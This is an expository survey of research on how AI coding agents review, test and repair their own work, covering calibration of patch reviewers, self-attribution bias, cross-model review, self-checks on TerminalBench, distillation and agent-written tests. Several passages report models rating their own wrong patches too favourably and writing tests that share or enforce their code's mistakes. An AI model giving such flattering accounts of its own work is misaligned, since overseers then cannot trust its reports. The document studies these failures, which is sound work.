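Having a reviewer hunt for bugs worked well on a task from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, where searches failed to return a particular identifier. The patch added one line to include the identifier in the list of fields to fetch. The standard reviewer noted that this matched how the code handled similar identifiers, and gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further and found that another function, which assembles the results, would leave the new field out even if the search fetched it. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch did fail.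 A reader could find this fault because all the evidence was in the code.

Across all the tasks, the prompt cut the share of failing patches given at least a 70% chance of being correct from 72% to 45%. It also reduced the expected calibration error, the average gap between estimated and actual success when estimates are grouped into bands, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The reviews took nearly twice as many steps and cost $0.52 each instead of $0.23.

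When most patches fail, however, an agent can improve its calibration just by lowering all its estimates. Kaddour and colleagues tested for this by comparing how far the prompt lowered the estimates for good and bad patches. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on patches that passed and 12 on patches that failed, so the prompt had simply lowered its estimates across the board. Platt scaling, a standard statistical correction, reduced the calibration error of GPT's original estimates to 0.01, far lower than the prompt did and with no extra review. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on good patches and 16 on bad ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. Larger drops on bad patches would be expected if the agents were finding real faults, but with so few tasks neither difference is statistically significant. The prompt may help more when an agent can also test its suspicions, as a later section discusses.

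### Rating a patch in the conversation that produced it

In these experiments, a separate agent always reviewed the patch. In practice, people often ask for a review in the same conversation by adding "now check your work". *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested what difference this makes.

A conversation with a model alternates between the user's turns and the model's. In one part of the study, models wrote patches for SWE-bench problems and rated their correctness on a ten-point scale, and the hidden tests decided which patches were right. Khullar and colleagues chose problems that an older, weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common. They asked for the rating in three ways:

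- in the same turn, where the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single response
- after a previous turn, where the patch stood in the model's own earlier message and the user then asked for a rating
- in a fresh context, where a new conversation began with the user presenting the patch.

The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 after a previous turn and 0.89 in the same turn. It fell because ratings of wrong patches rose more than ratings of correct ones; an equal rise wouldn't have changed it. Khullar and colleagues use the term "self-attribution bias" for a model's tendency to judge an action more favourably when the conversation implies that the model took it.

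The bias was strongest when the model had written the patch itself. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5 patches that the experimenters had placed in Claude's own earlier turn, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests the "now check your work" format on a fixed set of patches written by others may therefore see no problem, then get worse reviews once the model is checking its own patches.

Telling the model who wrote the patch had little effect. Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate the risk of patches with security flaws. In a fresh context, average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model, to another model or to nobody. They suggest that producing something commits the model to it, much as people defend choices they have made, but they leave the mechanism open. On that account, a label has little effect because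 it doesn't create the commitment. Labels may matter more for other kinds of work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), where the criteria included originality, identical material scored 0.29 to 0.57 points higher under a "self" label than under an "other" label, regardless of who had produced it.

Khullar and colleagues also varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could think before rating the security of its code, and found no consistent change in the bias. If carelessness were the cause, extra thought should have helped. The bias did weaken with longer reasoning in some cases, but they suspect this is because the long reasoning made the situation less like the one in which the model had written the code.

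The fresh-context AUROC of 0.99 is hard to reconcile with the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found, since in both studies a model judged its own patches in a new conversation. The tasks were different, and Khullar and colleagues had the model write each patch in one pass from files they supplied, which may have produced more obvious failures than a long agent run does. The drop from 0.99 to 0.89 is good evidence that the conversation affects the model's judgment, but the 0.99 is a poor guide to how well agents review their work on harder tasks.

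### Self-preference

Self-attribution bias is easy to confuse with self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output over that of people or other models. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* linked this tendency to models' ability to recognise their own writing. Researchers test for self-preference by comparing texts by different authors, and for self-attribution bias by changing only where the same text appears in the conversation.

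Self-preference can arise without favoritism, because a model that judges an answer partly by working out its own will tend to agree with a copy of itself. When the answer is wrong, the reviewing copy tends to make the same mistake, and moving the review to a new conversation doesn't make that less likely.

Kaddour and colleagues tested whether GPT and Gemini favoured their own patches on 25 tasks. Both models rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. GPT's patches also passed more often in the full sample, so both models may have been responding to better work, or to work that looked better, rather than favouring their own. Both were overconfident about their own and each other's patches.

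### A new conversation, another model, or running the code

A review in a new conversation removes any bias from having written the code, but the gaps in the model's knowledge remain. A different model may happen to know about the parser's default year in the birthday function, but running the function with 29 February as the input makes that knowledge unnecessary.

Neither study compared all three. Kaddour and colleagues tested review by the same model in a new conversation and ran the small comparison with another model. Khullar and colleagues compared reviews inside and outside the original conversation and had models rate each other's patches. In both studies, only the experimenters ran the code, to find out which patches were correct.

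Later work suggests that a new conversation helps only a little. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Claude scored 27.1% when reviewing in the original session and 28.6% in a new one, on a measure that combines how many errors a reviewer finds with how many of its reports are real. The difference is not significant. The records of the same-model reviews are incomplete, and Song excluded one set because it might not have been unedited model output.

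Adding a different model helped more. One review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews, each in a new session. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer.

Choosing the wrong reviewer can also make results worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two models 116 competition programming problems. The reviewer read the draft without being able to run it, then returned either the same program or a corrected one. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

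| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6 | 89.7 | 84.5 |

GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own drafts and broke 6, so reading alone can help substantially on short, self-contained problems. On Claude's drafts, it fixed 3 and broke 13. Claude's review of GPT's drafts brought the largest gain, but Claude working alone did slightly better than the pair, at about half the cost. Much of that gain may come from Claude, the stronger programmer, solving the problem again rather than finding what was wrong with the draft.

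Agreement between models is also weak evidence if the models are all overconfident. Before starting work, the three models in the study by Kaddour and colleagues all made the same pass-or-fail prediction on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### Newer models

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) is the closest later test of how well models judge finished code. Ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, reviewed changes to real Python projects. For each wrong change there was a correct one by the same model for the same request, so guessing would be right half the time. The reviewers worked in a new conversation, didn't know who had written the code, and could run their own tests. They were right 53% of the time.

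Seven of the ten models were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong changes. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best overall, accepting 77% of the wrong changes and rejecting 8% of the correct ones. By the formula in the first section, its approval raises the chance that a change is correct from 50% to only about 54%. The other three, all GPT models, were strict. GPT-6 Astra, for example, rejected 58% of the correct changes but still accepted 40% of the wrong ones.

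The GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong changes, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'. The likely cause is a correlated error, in which the model misreads a request the same way when writing a change and when reviewing it. Self-attribution bias cannot be the cause, because nothing in the conversation implied who wrote the changes.

Some reviewers that never run the code do much better. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.826 on 400 SWE-bench Verified tasks. This figure comes from comparing patches for the same task, while Kaddour and colleagues compared patches across different tasks. The model was also trained after all the tasks were published, so it may have memorized some of the official fixes.

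An agent's text may also contain signs of failure that its stated confidence does not reflect. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (Grotov and Malykh, 2026) tested predictions of whether an agent's next action would run without an error, which is an easier question than whether a patch is correct. The agent's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.57. A small second model, trained on earlier runs, reached 0.77 using the probability it assigned to each word of the agent's output.

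Extra effort seems to help a reviewer in a new conversation, although it did not eliminate self-attribution bias. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) covers 90 agent-written patches for Django, a web framework, that had all passed the benchmark's own tests. After stricter tests and a recheck of the labels, 55 counted as wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, which could run tests, accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort, 47% at medium and 45% at high, and rejected only 2 of the 35 correct ones at each setting. But for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stricter test may check something the original bug report did not require, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable. The other 23 are too few to show that effort helps.

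## Terminal agents running checks on their own work

A terminal agent works at a command line, where it can run programs, read files and query services. This lets it test its work at any point, which most of the reviewers in the last section could not do. The agent's final score is a poor measure of how good those tests are, because the agent may have fixed a wrong answer or broken a right one by the end of the run. Luo and colleagues, whose pass rates served as an example in the first section, instead compared the results of the agent's first checks with whether the work was correct at that point, for ten models.

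In one example, an agent writes a start-up script for a web service that uses a PostgreSQL database. The script should try to connect once a second and, when the database is ready, print a message and run whatever command the user supplied. It gets the database's address as one line of text containing the host, port and database name, so the agent writes a small parser to split the address. The script is now complete, but before submitting it, the agent tries an address with an explicit port. It gets an error saying that database "db:5432" does not exist, because the parser mistook the host and port for the database name. The agent replaces the parser with a standard database library, then tests both the waiting loop and the supplied command. Checking only the script's syntax would not have revealed the error.

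### Scoring the first complete attempt

The method has four steps.

1. Three language models read the record of a run, without seeing its official result. Each identifies the exact command after which the agent first had a complete candidate. The candidate may be wrong, but a plan or a half-finished program doesn't count.
2. The same models classify the agent's first round of checks on that candidate, up to the first repair. The checks either exposed an error, exposed none, or gave no usable result.
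3. Luo and colleagues start a fresh copy of the task's environment and replay the agent's commands up to the point found in step 1.
4. They run the benchmark's official tests on the result, which shows whether the candidate was correct, and compare this with the outcome of the agent's own checks.

For the start-up script, the replay would stop just after the agent wrote the version with the parser. That version is wrong, the agent's check exposed an error, and the final script works, so the run would count as a detected error and a successful repair.

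Each model attempted the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1 three times, which gave 2,669 usable runs. The agents produced a complete candidate in 96% of these runs, and 98% of the attempted replays gave a valid result.

Two labelling rules affect what the results mean. An error counts as exposed if it is visible in the output, even if the agent overlooks it. Any check of the finished work counts, however narrow, so an agent that lists a folder and sees that the required file exists is labelled as having passed its candidate.

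The agent also often wouldn't have called its first complete candidate finished. In one run, GLM-5.2 had to fill two gaps in a formal proof. It wrote the missing steps, compiled the file, got an error, corrected one step and compiled again. This counts as a wrong candidate that the agent detected and repaired, but most programmers would call it ordinary debugging.

The labels are a weak point because models made nearly all of them. Luo and colleagues compared the three judges with hand-corrected labels on only 20 runs, where the judges scored between 77% and 87%. That comparison covered whether a candidate existed, whether a check followed and what it showed, but not where the candidate first appeared, on which all three judges agreed exactly in 74% of runs. A majority vote probably removes some mistakes, but not those the judges share. If the judges tend to place the candidate too early,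 they count unfinished work as a wrong candidate and then credit the agent with finding its fault. This would make first attempts look worse and detection look better than they are.

### What the checks caught

| Rate | Average | Range across the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Complete candidates that the agent checked | 99.5% | 98.1–100% |
| Wrong candidates in which the checks exposed an error | 61.4% | 48.9–71.5% |
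| Error reports that concerned a wrong candidate | 92.7% | 85.5–98.7% |
| Correct candidates that passed | 90.3% | 86.8–93.1% |
| Passed candidates that were correct | 51.5% | 29.8–67.3% |
| Detected errors that the agent had repaired by the end | 49.4% | 23.7–75.7% |

The agents almost always checked their work, without being told to. All used the same harness, Terminus-2, which provides a terminal and asks for an analysis, a plan and some commands at each turn. Its basic instructions don't mention testing.

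An error report was usually right, but a pass was right only about half the time. The formula from the first section shows why. On average, 31.9% of first candidates were correct. The checks passed 90.3% of those and, since they exposed 61.4% of the wrong ones, also passed up to 38.6% of the wrong ones:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{pass})\approx\frac{0.319\times0.903}{0.319\times0.903+0.681\times0.386}\approx0.52.$$

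Out of every 100 candidates, about 32 are correct and 68 are wrong. The checks pass 29 of the correct ones and 26 of the wrong ones, so a candidate that passes is only slightly more likely to be correct than wrong. The checks report an error in the other 45 candidates, 42 of which are wrong.

Part of the difference comes from the difficulty of the tasks, since an error report made at random would be right 68% of the time. The shift in odds after each result measures the quality of the checks separately from that difficulty. A failed check multiplies the odds that the candidate is wrong by about 6.3, which is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. A pass multiplies the odds that it is correct by only 2.3. If half of all first candidates were correct and the checks stayed the same, a pass would be right 70% of the time and an error report 86%.

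Although a correct program seldom fails a sensible test, a faulty one can pass many tests that don't touch the fault. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to set up a shared folder at a particular location. Its first command failed because the system had no `sudo`, the program that runs commands with administrator rights. The agent concluded that it lacked permission, built the folder inside its home directory instead, and then listed the folder's access rights, which were all correct. This check was grounded and its output was accurate, but it didn't test whether the folder was in the required location.

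Poor coverage of this kind seems to be common. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, found it in 73.1% of 249 failed runs on engineering simulations. In 28.5% of those runs, the tests shared an error with the code, a problem discussed in the next section.

*CLI-Universe* (2026) reports a similar weakness in an analysis of failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2. Verification was the largest class of failure for all four leading models tested, at 47% to 60%. In these failures, Claude Opus 4.6 usually ran a check too shallow to reveal the fault, while GPT-5.3-Codex usually skipped the check or ran an incorrect one. Missing checks can be consistent with the 99.5% above because Luo and colleagues count even a glance at the output file as a check.

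The stronger agents detected a smaller share of their wrong candidates. GPT-5.5 detected 49.6% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 48.9%, against 69.8% for the small Qwen3.5-9B. Across the ten models, the published figures give a correlation of −0.92 between detection rate and final accuracy. This is probably because stronger models make fewer crude mistakes, so the mistakes left in their wrong candidates are harder to find, and not because they are worse at testing. Similarly, in the first section, models that judged answers by reading accepted more wrong answers from stronger models.

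Candidates that passed GPT-5.5's own checks were still more likely to be correct than those that passed Qwen3.5-9B's, at 64% compared with 30%. This is because 49% of GPT-5.5's first candidates were correct, compared with 12% of Qwen3.5-9B's. Higher reliability after a pass may therefore reflect better programming rather than better testing.

### From detection to repair

Accuracy rose from 31.9% for first candidates to 57.3% for final answers, an average gain of 25.4 percentage points. The gain ranged from 14.6 to 36.5 points across the models, so the agents did much of their useful work after producing a first candidate.

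Repairs of errors that the first checks exposed account for about 18 or 19 points of this gain, calculated by multiplying out each model's rates. Most of the remaining seven or so must come from candidates that passed the first round and that the agent corrected later. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, these later corrections account for roughly 17 of its 37 points. The 61.4% detection rate covers only the first round of checks, so it understates what some agents catch over a whole run.

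Luo and colleagues emphasise the correlation of 0.98 between a model's repair rate and its final accuracy. This is weak evidence that better repair causes better results. There are only ten models, and six of them belong to the Qwen family. The two measures also overlap, because every repaired candidate counts as a correct final answer. The accuracy of first candidates, before any repair, correlates with final accuracy just as strongly (also 0.98, based on the published figures). A model that is better at the tasks in general would do better on all three measures.

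A study by Zhao and colleagues may help explain why half of the detected errors remained. It covered 1,794 runs by seven older models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, under three harnesses. A model drafted the labels and human annotators finalised them. Visible signs of error appeared about as often in failed runs (72%) as in successful ones (74%). But in 92% of the successful runs the agent responded to at least one such sign while it could still recover, compared with 37% of the failed runs. Mistakes were common even in successful runs, 71% of which included a recovery from one.

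Many agents that did respond to errors worked on the wrong problem. Zhao and colleagues marked the point in each failed run after which they saw no correct recovery. In 24% of failed runs, the agent spent most of its remaining steps repairing something other than the real cause, and these runs accounted for 39% of all the steps wasted after that point. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, while failed ones took 12. The annotators knew how each run had ended, which may have affected their judgement of when recovery was no longer possible, but the difference in response to errors is large.

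Repair is also difficult when the detection comes from a reliable outside source. When agents submitted wrong changes to Python projects, Cuadron and Gupta told them only that verification had failed. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their mistakes after one such message and 54% to 59% after up to eight, with little improvement after the fourth. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three of these messages. The start-up script shows why the content of an error message matters, because "db:5432" in place of a database name points to the parser.

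Some agents may have run out of time. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks as Software* that more than half of failed runs on TerminalBench 2.1 ended at the time limit, with shares from 18% to 68% depending on the harness. An agent that detects an error a minute before the limit has little chance of repairing it.

### One benchmark and one harness

Luo and colleagues use the official tests as ground truth for each candidate, so their labels are only as accurate as those tests. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in the previous version of TerminalBench and repaired them to produce TerminalBench 2.1. In one task, the agent had to speed up a database query, and the tests required the database file to stay identical byte for byte. The instructions never mentioned this requirement, so an agent could not have discovered it by checking its work against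 them. After repairs, the pass rates on five tasks rose from at most 15% to over 50%, because the old tests had been rejecting valid solutions. Luo and colleagues used the repaired version, so their labels should be better than earlier ones, though undiscovered defects may remain.

The choice of harness also affects the results. Buchanan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than with Terminus-2, and that most of this gap disappeared with more time. Rates measured only with Terminus-2, particularly the repair rate, may therefore differ with other harnesses.

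Terminal-Bench may also be a poor guide to everyday work. Scores on it correlated only weakly (0.20) with scores on *TerminalWorld* (2026), a set of tasks taken from recordings of people using the command line. The general pattern does seem to hold in other settings, though the exact percentages are less likely to. In the study by Cuadron and Gupta, which used newer models, other tasks and other harnesses, agents also submitted work once their own tests passed, and those tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake.

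### Learning to check from one's own candidates

Developers often improve a small model, the student, by training it to reproduce a stronger model's runs on many tasks. These runs include plenty of checking and repair, but only of the stronger model's (the teacher's) candidate solutions. After training, the student has to check its own solutions, which contain different and often worse mistakes.

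Researchers call this problem covariate shift. A learner that copies an expert drifts into situations the expert never got into, and has no example of what to do there. DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, lets the learner act and then trains it on what the expert would have done in the situations it reaches. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) adapts this for coding agents. The learner starts a task, the expert takes over at a random turn, and training uses only the expert's part. Compared with copying whole expert runs, this gave relative improvements of 14% for a smaller learner and 13% for a larger one.

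The training helped the larger student much more when it left out the student's own steps. Before training, this student solved 31.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection from SWE-bench. Afterwards it solved 40.0% when its own steps were left out, but only 31.8% when they were included.

In Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation, Luo and colleagues make the switch at a more specific point, just after the student produces its first complete candidate.

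- The student works on a task until it has a complete candidate, right or wrong.
- The teacher, GLM-5.2, continues from the same history and the same state of the terminal. A temporary instruction tells it to check the candidate, repair any fault and check again.
- Luo and colleagues keep the run only if the final result passes the official tests, and delete the temporary instruction from the record.
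- They train the student on the teacher's part of the run.

Training reduces the loss, which measures how unlikely the student finds the teacher's actions. At each of the teacher's steps, the student sees the task and everything that has happened so far, including its own candidate, and assigns a probability to the teacher's next action. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, summed over the teacher's steps. The student's own steps provide context but add nothing to the loss, so training doesn't encourage the student to repeat the mistakes that led to a bad candidate. Correct candidates are also useful, because the student learns from them how to confirm that the work is right and then stop.

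For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained the same students on complete teacher runs for the same tasks, about 7,500 per student. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three evaluation runs.

| Student | Test | Untrained | Whole teacher runs | Teacher's checking and repair only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | TerminalBench 2.1 | 26.6 | 27.7 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | TerminalBench 2.1 | 46.4 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
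| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | TerminalBench 2.1 | 38.2 | 45.3 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified | 62.0 | 36.1 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | SWE-bench Verified | 70.5 | 64.1 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 65.7 | 53.5 | 70.0 |

On TerminalBench, students trained with the new method scored 9.7 to 16.9 points higher than untrained students and 4.5 to 8.6 points higher than students trained to copy whole runs. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks were unlike the training tasks, copying whole runs made all three students worse, the smallest by nearly 26 points. With the new method, the smallest lost about two points and the other two improved. The SWE-bench runs also used a different harness, OpenHands, so the unfamiliar interface may have hurt the scores of students that had copied whole runs as much as the unfamiliar tasks did.

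Of the average gain of 12.7 points on TerminalBench, 5.5 came from better first candidates, even though the training never rewarded the student for writing them. Perhaps the student learned something about solving the tasks from watching the teacher fix its work, or learned to anticipate what a check would find. The other 7.2 points came from better detection and repair after the first candidate, but it is unclear which of the two improved more.

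Luo and colleagues also tested whether it was important that the mistakes used in training were the student's own. They trained Qwen3.5-9B four times on the same tasks, each time with GLM-5.2 doing the checking and repair but with a different model writing the candidate. The student scored 33.3% with its own candidates, 31.5% and 31.8% with those of the two larger Qwen models, and 29.2% with the teacher's. The theory predicts this order, but each figure averages three evaluation runs with a standard deviation of up to five points, so only the difference between the student's own candidates and the teacher's is at most suggestive.

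Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) combined a similar idea with reinforcement learning in *ReTerm*. They let the student fail a task, saved the state of the machine, and had a teacher continue from there. The student trained on the successful recoveries, then repeatedly tried to recover from its own failures, with a reward whenever the result passed the tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Qwen3.5-9B rose from 20.2% to 25.8% after imitation and to 34.8% after reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which every attempt started from the beginning of a task, reached 28.0%, which is six fewer tasks out of 89.

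Xie and colleagues mainly trained repair, because they told the model in each recovery exercise that its previous attempt had failed. Luo and colleagues' student models also had examples of finding out whether anything was wrong. The improvement Xie and colleagues reported held under all four harnesses they tried, at 6.7 to 14.6 points, but recovery remained difficult. The trained model recovered from at most 32% of its errors in planning, implementation, verification, and managing time and resources, and did better only with mistakes in using commands.

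## Tests that coding agents write for themselves

Coding agents often write tests for their own code, even when the user hasn't asked for any. A test's oracle is whatever it uses to decide between pass and fail, usually an expected result to compare the output with. The same model often produces both the code and the oracle, so both can contain the same mistake.

### How one misreading produces two mistakes

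Suppose a user asks an agent for a function that counts the days of leave an employee takes from one date to another. The agent writes the function and a test for it:

```python
from datetime import date

def leave_days(first, last):
    return (last - first).days

def test_leave_days():
    assert leave_days(date(2027, 3, 1), date(2027, 3, 5)) == 4
```

Someone who takes leave from Monday 1 March to Friday 5 March 2027 uses five days, because the first and last days both count. The agent has understood "from Monday to Friday" as the difference between the two dates, which is four. Its function returns 4 and its test checks for 4, so the test passes. Fifty more tests based on the same misreading would pass too.

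The test would still catch a crash, or a later change that made the function return 3. But it can't catch the misreading, and if somebody later corrects the function, the test will fail as if the correction were a new bug. Some of the failed engineering simulations in the last section had the same problem.

An agent can sometimes avoid making the same mistake in its code and its test by checking an outside source. *REAgent* (Kuang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in the web framework Django involving compressed files with names ending in ".Z". The bug report didn't give the name that Python's standard library uses for this kind of compression, and DeepSeek-V3.2 assumed it was "Z" when it is "compress". A test that supplies "Z" directly would repeat the error, but one that passes a real file name through the library would expose it. The agent can't use a library to find out whether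 the first and last dates both count as leave, so it has to ask the user or find the company's rules.

An agent can also produce a wrong oracle by basing the expected result on what the code currently does. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 past changes to three Python projects, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed. A language model then wrote tests for the changed code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the model's tests enforced the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed the fault, and most of the rest gave the same result on both versions.

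The set-up made this outcome likely, because the model never saw the correct code and had up to six turns to revise each test until it passed. But Charoosaei and colleagues point out that other test generators work in much the same way. After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the bad tests still passed only on the faulty code.

### Do agents that write tests solve more problems?

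*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. In 3,000 of them, six models each attempted the same 500 tasks with a simple harness that recommends testing edge cases but otherwise leaves testing to the model.

| Model | Tasks with new test files (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
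| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6 | 74.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4 | 71.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6 | 63.4 |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6 | 61.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4 | 60.0 |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file and did nearly as well as the best model. But the models differ in many other ways, so the table is weak evidence of how much writing tests helps any one of them.

The other 2,000 runs are more informative because they compare each model with itself. Chen and colleagues told GPT-5.2 and Gemini to write at least one new test file, and told Kimi and DeepSeek not to write any. GPT-5.2 wrote tests on 466 tasks where it had written none before. It solved 359 tasks, the same number as before, gaining 27 that it had previously failed and losing 27 that it had solved. Gemini solved 5 fewer tasks with more tests, while DeepSeek solved 9 fewer and Kimi 13 fewer with less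 testing. None of these differences is statistically significant. Kimi processed 49% less input text per task when told not to write tests.

One possible reason for the small effect is that most of these files did little automatic checking. The files from five of the models (GPT-5.2 wrote too few to include) contained 44,196 statements that print a value and only 8,796 assertions, which stop the program if a condition is false. A printed value is checked only when the agent reads it and decides whether it looks right. If the agent expects `leave_days` to return 4 and sees 4, it will carry on, whether or not 4 is correct. Over half of the assertions required one exact value, like the one in the leave test, so they were only as good as the agent's idea of the answer.

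These results do not show that agents can do without testing, because Chen and colleagues counted only new Python files whose names marked them as tests. Under every prompt, an agent could still run the project's existing human-written tests or type a quick check into the terminal. The effect of the ban is also uncertain. For Kimi, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so the tests may have helped. Each model attempted each task only once under each prompt, so some of the 54 changed results for GPT-5.2 are probably due to chance.

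### How well the tests separate right code from wrong

In *SWE-Mutation*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the tests directly. They started from real bugs with known fixes and had an agent plant subtle mistakes in the fixed code. The project's own tests had to catch each mistake, which confirmed it was a real fault. For comparison, they also used preset rules to create simple faults. Seven models then wrote a set of tests from scratch for each bug.

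In the table, a set of tests is valid if it fails on the original bug and passes on the correct fix. The other two columns give the percentage of planted faults that the tests caught.

| Model | Valid sets of tests (%) | Simple faults caught (%) | Realistic faults caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.8 | 75.4 | 63.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20.6 | 73.3 | 37.5 |
| GLM-4.6 | 15.2 | 73.9 | 39.8 |
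| Kimi K2 | 14.6 | 74.1 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 12.4 | 72.2 | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10.2 | 72.9 | 36.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 8.0 | 55.6 | 25.6 |

Six of the seven models score almost equally well on simple faults, but the average detection rate falls from 71% on simple faults to 40% on realistic ones. Part of that fall is by design, because Sun and colleagues chose realistic faults that several model-written sets of tests had already missed. The detection rates may also be too high, because the paper's definition of detection doesn't clearly require the correct code to pass the tests. A test that fails on all code might therefore be counted as catching every fault. The low share of valid test sets is the more worrying result, although all seven models date from 2025.

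Better editing tools helped the models write tests that ran, but improved the quality of those tests less. When DeepSeek-V3.1 used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, instead of plain terminal commands, its share of valid test sets doubled to 20.4%, but it caught only 39.1% of the realistic faults.

Kuang and colleagues had similar results when they simply asked models to write tests. Only about 13% of the test scripts were correct, meaning that they reproduced the bug, passed once the official fix was in place, and raised no false alarms about other behaviour. In their own method, the model first writes a detailed requirement, including the expected behaviour and how to confirm that the bug is gone, and then writes ten test scripts from it. If a patch fails any of the scripts, the model looks for conflicts, omissions and ambiguities in the requirement and revises it. After up to four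 rounds, an average of 44% of the scripts were correct.

Most of the scripts were therefore still wrong, but running them worked better than relying on a model's judgment. When Kuang and colleagues replaced the tests with a model that judged by reading whether the requirement was met, the share of solved problems fell by 7.7 percentage points on average. Some of that drop probably occurred because, without the tests, far more patches were too malformed to be applied to the code, a fault that even a badly chosen test reveals.

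### Four ways to rely less on the author's assumptions

Programmers had to deal with mistakes shared by code and its tests long before agents did, and they have developed several techniques that make a test depend less on what whoever wrote the code believed.

An end-to-end test operates the whole product as a user would. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) gives the example of an online shop. The test registers a customer, puts an item in the cart and tries to check out, but the "Place order" button stays disabled because the payment form never loaded. Tests of the separate functions could all pass despite this fault. The oracle is simple because it takes no calculation to know that a customer should be able to place an order. An end-to-end test of the leave system would be less conclusive, because the agent would still have to know how many days the balance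 should fall by.

In property-based testing, the test writer states a rule that should hold for every input, and a library generates many inputs to look for one that breaks it. For the leave function, one such rule is that splitting a period into two shouldn't change the total. The agent's function counts two days from Monday to Wednesday and one from Thursday to Friday, a total of three, but it counts four from Monday to Friday. The test therefore fails, even though it doesn't include an expected number of days.

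Agents have found real bugs this way. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe an agent they built that reads a library's code and documentation, works out what should always be true of the code, and tests it. The agent found that a function in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, sometimes returned negative numbers when drawing from a distribution that contains only positive ones. NumPy's developers accepted a fix.

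The rule can also be wrong. The agent reported a bug in a function that calculates the date of Easter, because some of the dates weren't Sundays. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function was using the older Julian calendar. When Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50 of the agent's 984 reports, 56% described real bugs. Among the reports that a model had scored most highly, 86% did.

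Differential testing means running two programs on the same inputs and investigating any difference in their outputs. It suits a rewrite of an old system, where the old program supplies the expected results. If the company already had payroll software that counted leave correctly, running both programs on last year's requests would reveal the agent's mistake. Osmani recommends using random inputs or a sample of real traffic, and keeping a list of the differences that people have approved, because the new program may be meant to behave differently in places. The method only catches mistakes that the two programs don't share, so it may miss a misreading of the task if the same agent writes both.

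Mutation testing, which Sun and colleagues adapted for their benchmark, checks the tests themselves. A tool makes small changes to the code, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and runs the tests again. If the tests still pass, they aren't sensitive to that part of the code. This finds gaps in the tests but not wrong oracles. If the tool happened to add one day to the result of `leave_days`, the function would become correct. The agent's test would then fail, and the tool would count the failure as a success for the test.

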